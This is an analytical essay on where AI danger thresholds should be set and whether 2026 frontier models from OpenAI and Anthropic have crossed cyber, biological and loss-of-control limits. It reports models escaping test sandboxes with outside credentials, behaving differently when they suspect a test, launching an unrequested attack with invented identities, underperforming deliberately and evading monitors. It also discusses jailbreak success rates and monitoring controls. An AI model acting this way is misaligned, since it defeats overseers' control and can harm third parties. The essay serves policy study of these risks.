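The rule leaves out a gradual kind of harm that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). She distinguishes decisive risks, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, each of which makes the others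 harder to repair. For example, people who no longer trust official information are less likely to follow instructions after a cyberattack.

A simple model shows how such a catastrophe could fall outside the definition. Suppose these harms reduce society's capacity to absorb shocks by 3 per cent a year. After 20 years, 54 per cent of the original capacity is left. A shock that takes up 60 per cent of the original capacity would have been survivable at the start but now causes a collapse. This could happen without the harms ever killing 50 people in one incident. The final shock could be a natural pandemic to which no AI model contributed, so a developer could truthfully report that its models had never posed a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

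Kasirzadeh shows that this route is possible and explains how the harms could reinforce one another, but does not measure the rate of decline. The 3 per cent here is invented. Societies also recover between shocks, sometimes with better institutions than before. If repairs and reforms restored 3 per cent a year, the decline in the example would stop.

Good legal reasons support the single-incident rule even if accumulative risk is real. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it and to include its date. A slow loss of public trust has no date, so nobody could decide when the 15 days began. Investigators can also examine one attack and establish what the model did, whereas a court would struggle to divide responsibility for distrust among several AI companies, social media and politicians. Penalties based on such a judgement would be unpredictable and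 easy to contest.

Adding up all harms could also make a model's number of users matter more than how dangerous it is. As in the earlier example of dangerous advice, a model with a billion users could pass the 50-person level even if each user faced a very small risk, while a far more capable model with a thousand users might not. Other laws, such as those on product liability, consumer protection and discrimination, already deal with many of these separate harms.

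These arguments are stronger for incident reports than for risk assessments, because a developer can estimate a yearly total of harm without dating it or establishing who is to blame. Lawmakers could therefore keep the single-incident rule for reports and penalties, and ask developers to assess cumulative harm as well. The EU's rules come close to this, since developers report individual serious incidents but also have to assess systemic risks that grow with a model's reach. Evidence of cumulative harm would be hard to gather because death certificates do not record whether a person had relied on a chatbot. A developer would have to compare users with similar people who do not use the model, and after a few years there may be too few of them.

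## Which of these lines have the AI models of 2026 crossed?

Under American and European laws, developers judge how dangerous their own models are, so most assessments of the 2026 models come from the companies that sell them. OpenAI found in September that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both act as though their strongest models could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, but neither thinks its models have reached its threshold for novel weapons.

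### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

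The best evidence comes from the tests on real software in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work but gave no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the isolated space where it runs web pages. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

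Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's experts describe attacks on only a browser and an operating system.

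The two findings may be compatible. Testers can mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular tested without internet access, while Astra had web access in OpenAI's tests. A flaw in a popular browser also exposes many computers at once. Still, the Critical rating is a judgement based on incomplete evidence, not on a test that Astra passed. A cautious company would probably make the same judgement, since wrongly clearing such a model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting it.

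The rating also does not show that Astra could cause harm at OpenAI's severity level. OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, an attack on infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A loss of a few billion dollars would exceed California's financial threshold but fall far below the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework.

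In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. The simulated company had no staff or software actively defending it, so the result is closer to OpenAI's description of High than to Critical. High covers complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

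### Did OpenAI halt development?

In the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to halting work on any model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra did so before the update.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security controls, but other work on the model continued. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical.

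By then OpenAI had described the new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They include stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of what models do and how they reason. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

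On a lenient reading, OpenAI followed its instruction, because it had specified safeguards before it formally found that Astra was Critical. On a stricter reading it did not, because the framework also calls for extreme caution with models that are only forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI kept training and testing Astra on a smaller scale while still working out the new standard. It also wrote that standard knowing which model would have to meet it. On either reading, OpenAI treated the threshold as a reason to add safeguards while development continued, rather than as a point at which to stop.

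### The same model with and without safeguards

Safeguards can reduce the risk a model poses without reducing its ability. Astra can attack well-protected software, but OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work and planned to give defenders wider access later. When tested with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping, Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

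Refusal alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds automated filters and treats suspicious accounts more strictly. Repeated jailbreak attempts are also easier to notice than a single one.

Anthropic makes the distinction explicit by selling one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The two have the same ability but different safeguards, so under the formula P(H ≥ s | c) ≤ t, one could be above the upper limit and the other below it.

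The US government seems to have reasoned this way. In June it restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. Access to Mythos 5 later returned, but only for a smaller group.

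Safeguards can also become looser while a model's ability grows. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If Anthropic is wrong, the released model could pass the upper limit, even though most customers would see fewer blocked requests as an improvement.

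### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the tests for these thresholds and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic thinks would prevent it from replacing a rare expert. Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, "with some uncertainty", in that model's *System Card* (2026).

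Whether a model has crossed a line also depends on how the threshold is worded. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That might have met the February version of CB-2, before Anthropic revised it to require that a model stand in for a leading specialist. Anthropic called the revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

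Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, came closer. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. thezvi agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have been high enough.

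OpenAI does publish such numbers. It rates Astra High in biology, and the model did not reach the provisional Critical threshold on any of OpenAI's current tests. The table shows three of these tests, with the better result where OpenAI tested two versions.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
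| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

How far OpenAI's models are from the thresholds depends on the test. If every generation improved by as much as Astra did over Sol, the models would reach the protein threshold after two more generations and the coronavirus threshold after fifteen, but would never reach the gene-therapy virus threshold. OpenAI set the thresholds partly on the advice of outside experts and expects to change them. The tests use harmless stand-ins for weapons work, so a model that passed all of them might still be unable to help with a weapon.

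### A trial with novices

The finding that models can help novices make known weapons seems to conflict with the best experiment on the question. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. The trial's main measure was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group did. The difference was not significant.

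Those percentages represent four and five people, respectively. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI help had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, although that difference could also have been due to chance.

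The trial's models were also more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and the standards of proof differ. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed that AI helped, whereas a cautious developer adds safeguards unless it can be confident that AI does not help. The trial's result and Anthropic's decision can therefore both be right.

The trial is still a reason to doubt conclusions based on written tests. Astra scored 48 per cent on OpenAI's questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures, well above the 36 per cent needed to rank in the top fifth of experts with doctorates. But a novice given a correct answer still has to do the laboratory work by hand, and the mid-2025 models had also done well on biology questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a model from 2026.

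Even a much larger trial could not show whether a model is below a strict limit. In the earlier worked example, a company could tolerate a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. To detect a rise that small from a starting rate of 6.6 per cent, researchers would need about a million novices in each group.

### How good is the evidence on loss of control?

Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In July, it rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5. Since August, it has rated the risk "low", because models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

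In its August risk report, Anthropic argues for that rating in detail. It claims that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that shows up throughout a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent. Anthropic lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

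That reason became more important in November. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects one could produce the same low rate as a model that always behaves well.

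OpenAI's evidence has a similar weakness. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. When it revised the system card on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

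In a different setting, AISI found that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, The Next Web reported in September. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The attack inserted malicious code into software outside the scope of the task. According to Notebookcheck, the tactics included inventing identities and making honest contributions to win the developers' trust. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the difference, since a less capable model could try the same attack and fail. But a more skilled model can be more dangerous even if it exceeds its instructions less often.

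Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. This seems to put Astra beyond OpenAI's example of a Tier 1 model, but OpenAI has not shown that the model evades detection as reliably as Tier 2 requires.

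OpenAI did not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision did not require OpenAI to estimate how many people the model might kill.

### Research speed

Anthropic's models may be closer to the threshold for automated AI research than to any other. A doubling in the pace of AI progress could trigger that threshold. In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was "far from" replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures showed no lasting doubling.

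Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that Anthropic therefore could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. The estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in ability.

Anthropic could reply that its July revision doesn't count a speed-up if other obstacles cancel it out, but that rule makes the threshold a poor warning. With an estimate of 1.9 and an upper figure of 3, nobody can tell whether the true number is above or below 2.

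In late November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution, not a response to any incident or specific concern, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic will also wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one, An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* reports. The wait gives staff time to notice a problem before it can spread to the next model.

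### Is there still a useful system below each limit?

Models have passed the lower edge of the useful-but-safe range for at least some safety tasks. In an Anthropic study published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an AI oversight problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's feedback. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong model that it closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The AI agents closed 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

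The result has limits. The agents worked on a problem that a computer could score, and some tried to cheat. People still had to choose the problem and check the results. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its own commercial models, it found no significant improvement.

Security work offers more practical evidence. Anthropic used its models to find more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, then fixed them. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws. Skill at finding flaws makes a model useful for this work, but it also brings the model closer to the cyber thresholds.

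| Harm that defines danger | Have the strongest models reached the limit by ability alone? | Is there a useful system below the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | Yes for known weapons, in the judgement of OpenAI and Anthropic | Perhaps Claude Sonnet 5; stronger models only if their safeguards work |
| Civilizational damage | No for novel weapons, in the judgement of both companies; unclear for cyberattacks | Probably Claude Opus 5.5; Astra only if its cyber safeguards work |
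| Irreversible loss of control | Probably not, but the tests are weak evidence | Probably, with an unknown margin |
| Human extinction | No sign that they have | Yes |

If the danger threshold is set at mass casualties, a developer who insisted on a model that was harmless even without safeguards would have to give up most of the research ability gained in 2026. Anthropic was uncertain but judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons. Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Anthropic gave its successor, Sonnet 5.5, the protections meant for a model that had reached CB-1.

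Defining danger as civilizational damage leaves a larger gap between the threshold and what current models can do, because a model can be a helpful scientific assistant without being able to replace a leading weapons specialist. The size of the gap is less certain for cyberattacks. Astra can find new ways into well-protected software, but nobody has shown that it could keep power, water and payments down for weeks while engineers tried to restore them.

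The range is widest for extinction. Of the abilities that RAND considered necessary, current models come closest to having persuasion. They still run in data centres that people build, power and repair, and they do not control the factories that an extinction attempt would need. The conclusion that they have not crossed this line rests more on people's control of that infrastructure than on tests of the models, and it offers little reassurance to a developer who expects an AI system to take control first.

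## Which severity level should set the limit?

Which limit should count is a separate question from which limits the 2026 models have passed. People disagree about the right severity level partly because of ethics and partly because they differ on how far to trust estimates of something that has never happened.

### Harms people can learn from

If the severity level is low, people can find out that they were wrong and survive the mistake. If a type of plant has run for n years without a major accident, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n. To show from experience alone that chemical plants meet HSE's limit of one accident in 5,000 years, inspectors would need 15,000 plant-years without an accident. A group of 1,500 similar plants could supply that record in a decade, but nobody can collect such a record for extinction.

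Insurers and courts can also deal with smaller harms. An insurer can price the risk of a cyberattack if it has seen enough of them, and a court can make a company pay for 50 deaths. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei as writing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. But Amodei doesn't think liability is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. One reason is that a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage would go bankrupt without paying for most of it, so its owners have little financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion.

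The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a harm it can pay for, courts would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused. Suppose careless testing has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $1 billion. Since the company would be sued over the smaller harm only one time in ten, the court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages. But the court would need an estimate of the 0.01 per cent chance, and a low severity level was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

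Setting the limit at a low severity level also leaves a margin before more severe harms become possible, at least for misuse, where smaller harms probably become possible first. Sabotage by an AI system may not follow that order.

The main objection to a low severity level is that it covers ordinary technology. Crop-dusting planes, chemistry textbooks and ammonia tanks can contribute to 50 deaths. Lawmakers must then add conditions about how much a model contributes and in what way, and those conditions can matter more than the number of deaths. A low level can also prohibit systems that safety researchers want to use. That loss is small if a slightly less capable model can do the same research, but Carlsmith's argument depends on the most capable safe systems being much more useful than the rest.

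Holden Karnofsky suggests a way to choose a level that takes this cost into account. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, he looks for capabilities that should trigger strong protections. He wants each capability to have a plausible threat model, to be one that could cause enough harm to justify expensive protections, and to be one that AI might achieve fairly soon.

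The second criterion sets the severity level according to the cost of prevention. If protecting a model costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, the disaster has to cost at least $100 billion before the protection pays for itself. This may be why developers who had expensive measures in mind chose figures in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The level should also fall as protections get cheaper. A filter that works equally well but costs $10 million would pay for itself against a $1 billion disaster. A single level for every precaution therefore makes little sense under Karnofsky's method, because halting a training run costs far more than checking who is buying access.

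### Putting extinction first

Bostrom draws a much stronger conclusion from Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he proposes that people who want to do good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If at least 10^16 future lives are at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves at least 100 million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, preventing a disaster that kills thousands is a minor concern unless the disaster also affects humanity's survival.

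The same reasoning seems to justify long delays. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who adds up all future well-being, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify postponing humanity's expansion into space by more than 10 million years. On this view, developers should accept a very long wait for AI's benefits if waiting makes extinction even slightly less likely.

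Many philosophers reject the premise that it is bad for possible people never to exist. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On such a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who is never born loses nothing. With eight billion people alive, Parfit's first war would kill 7.92 billion and his second would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only those deaths would think the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second, whereas Parfit thought the second step was worse.

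Parfit replied that a government's decision to burn coal or conserve it changes who meets whom and when they have children. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If those people inherit a ruined climate but still have lives worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, and a strict person-affecting view implies that nobody can complain. Most people think the policy is wrong anyway. Defenders have weakened the view to avoid this result. Some compare how well off future people would be under each policy, whoever they are, but attach no value to how many there are. On that version, ruining the climate is wrong, but extinction is bad only because it harms the people alive when it happens.

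The person-affecting reply removes the case for putting the prevention of extinction above almost everything else, but much of the case for taking extinction seriously remains. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median forecasts were 12 per cent for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3 per cent for extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 3 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths. The other 9 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, adds at least 72 million, and would match extinction only if such catastrophes killed about 2.7 billion people on average. So if the experts' forecasts are roughly right, extinction could account for most of the expected deaths even without counting future generations.

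That proviso is the practical weakness of a high severity level. The concerned and sceptical groups convened by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170 in their estimates of the risk, and no event can show which group was right until it is too late to matter. A company that stops only when a model could cause extinction will get no warning from that definition, so it has to rely on an argument that the model still lacks some necessary ability.

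Someone who cares most about extinction therefore has a reason to set the limit at a less severe level. If AI systems could take control first and kill people later, the useful place for the limit is below the loss of control. If failures at lower levels provide the only evidence about how well safeguards work, it makes sense to regulate those failures too. Bostrom's argument is about how much extinction matters, not where to put the threshold.

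### Weighing extinction against growth

None of these positions asks what people would give up by stopping. The economist Charles Jones asks that in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g while people use it, but each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. People choose how many years T to use it before they switch it off for good. Consumption is 1 at the start, so it ends at e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Expected well-being is

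e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

where u is the well-being a person gets from a given level of consumption. People should stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates that v is about 6 in the United States today. In his main example, AI brings growth (g) of 10 per cent a year at a risk (δ) of 1 per cent a year, so g/δ is 10. AI is worth using at first, because 6 is less than 10, and people should stop using it when v reaches 10.

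How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. Economists describe this with a number γ, which also measures aversion to risk. If γ is 1, well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption and v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.6.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction along the way |
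|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

A modest change in attitude to risk cuts the technology's use from four decades to less than five years, even when the technology and its danger stay the same. Richer people gain less from each rise in income, and they have more to lose by dying. At γ = 2, this effect is so strong that unlimited consumption would raise a person's well-being only from 6 to 7 on the model's scale, so no amount of wealth could justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven.

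Longer lives change the result because extra years do not lose value in the way that extra wealth does. Suppose people face a 1 per cent yearly chance of death and also discount each later year by 1 per cent. They can then expect the equivalent of 50 years. If AI halved the chance of death through better medicine, they could expect about 67. A person who cared only about those years would accept a one-off risk of up to 25 per cent, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Jones's calculations give cut-offs of about that size when AI doubles life expectancy, even for people who care little about more consumption. Because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life, diminishing returns to wealth no longer give people a reason to refuse the gamble.

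Even the 4 per cent is far more than any safety regulator would allow. With v at 6 and growth of 10 per cent, the model's limit on yearly extinction risk is 1.7 per cent, more than ten billion times the limit given by extending the British line to eight billion deaths. Because the model counts extinction only as everyone's death, this is the same as accepting 133 million expected deaths a year in exchange for growth. A regulator would object that the people who die are not necessarily the people who get rich, and that most of them never agreed to the trade.

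Jones also compares using AI with giving it up for good, but a developer can usually wait instead. If five years of safety research halved δ, waiting could be worth more than the growth lost. People who count future generations have a further reason to wait, since those generations will get the medicine even if it arrives 20 years late. For an 80-year-old, a 20-year delay may be as bad as a ban. Choosing a severity level does not remove this conflict between the interests of living and future people.

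### Duties that rise with the harm

Setting several severity levels, each with its own duties, would avoid the need to choose only one. *Risk Tiers* (2025), by Nicholas Caputo and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that companies and governments sort advanced AI systems into shared tiers by risk, with stronger safeguards in the higher tiers. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues advise mapping the likelihood of each harm against its severity, leaving a margin of safety, and consulting people outside the companies about what is intolerable. They would apply this approach to discrimination and deception as well as to weapons.

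Tiers fit Karnofsky's point about cost, since developers can take cheap precautions early and expensive ones later. Tiers also let developers learn from experience, because if attackers keep getting past the lower tier's safeguards, developers have evidence that they are not ready for the next tier.

Most tiered schemes intend work to continue after a model enters the lower tier. This is difficult because the safeguards then have to improve as fast as the models. Suppose that safeguards are just good enough when they let through one dangerous request in 100, and that the hazard doubles with each generation of models. After five generations, they can let through only one in 3,200. A company that kept its original filter would still comply with its first assessment but would be running 32 times the risk it had accepted.

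People also get used to danger that has not yet hurt them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA engineers found damage to the rubber seals of the space shuttle's boosters after several flights. Because the shuttle had come back safely each time, they gradually accepted the damage, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. An AI company that has spent a year above its lower tier without a disaster may come to accept the risk in the same way, even though, by the calculation above, one year without a disaster is compatible with almost any yearly risk.

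Crossing the lower tier is therefore safe only if the higher tier is a firm stop. OpenAI's experience with Astra is not encouraging, because the company treated its highest threshold as a reason to add safeguards while work continued. Defenders of tiers could say that a good system should work this way, since a halt is only a means of getting safeguards in place. But OpenAI, which wanted to continue, also decided that the safeguards were enough. Raman and colleagues' advice to involve outsiders matters most when that decision is made.

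### Making society harder to hurt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think limits on capability are mostly the wrong tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because people had to find uses for them and reorganise their work. They therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and argue that governments should invest in resilience, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm.

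They give a good reason to look for defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so the best defences are email filters and browsers that warn people about fake websites. Restricting powerful models to a few companies could even make society more fragile, because a single flaw would affect everyone who depends on the same model. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic restrictions. Resilience measures such as backup power and disease surveillance don't require that estimate, because they are useful whatever happens with AI.

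However, slow adoption also helps attackers. NotPetya spread partly because many organisations had not installed an available patch. If hospitals and water companies take years to adopt new defences while criminals need only days to adopt a new model, the gap between them grows with each release. Limiting access to a model's capabilities for a few months, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, supports resilience by giving defenders time to catch up.

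Resilience also helps least against the largest harms. A country can recover from a week without electricity, but no one can recover from extinction, so resilience helps there only if it prevents or contains the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ability is not the same as power, and that people can keep capable systems from gaining power through ordinary engineering such as restricted permissions, monitoring and audits. The Hugging Face break-in can support either side. OpenAI's agents escaped because such controls were weak, which shows both that the controls matter and that a leading company can fail to put them in place.

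Resilience lowers the hazard h(c) that a given capability creates. This raises the upper limit but does not remove it, so someone still has to decide how much remaining hazard is too much, and for what harm.

### Limits that name no harm

In November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits that seem to avoid choosing a severity level. OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November. On 30 November, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the same day.

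OpenAI wants to measure models mainly by perplexity. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers show it N tokens that it has not seen in training and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. The table gives Pachocki's figures. The third column converts them into the average probability of the correct token (a geometric average), assuming that he uses natural logarithms.

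| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

The last row contains Pachocki's best argument. Important abilities appeared as models got better at prediction, and nobody knew in advance which would appear when. He does not know what will come at 0.7, and OpenAI may not be testing for it. A list of harms, each with its own capability threshold, can't protect people from a danger that isn't on it. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring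 a model's written reasoning.

He also admits that perplexity has four weaknesses. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it a small improvement in score could mean a large gain in ability.

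The third weakness is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who wrote the thezvi posts cited earlier, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity although almost three years separated them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time by teaching models to reason. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful and wants other companies to publish their scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural basis for limits.

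Infocom reports that OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. How well a score indicates a particular danger could also depend on the text used in the test. A company might improve its score by training on more software, which would bring the model closer to the cyber thresholds but reveal little about its knowledge of virology.

Whether such a limit avoids the choice of severity depends on how people would set it. Someone has to decide between a first limit of 0.70 and one of 0.65, and the only reason to prefer the stricter one is a belief about what a model at 0.65 might do and how bad that would be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They do say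 that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". The harm they have in mind is therefore an irreversible loss of control, the third of the four severity levels, but they do not define it or give its probability.

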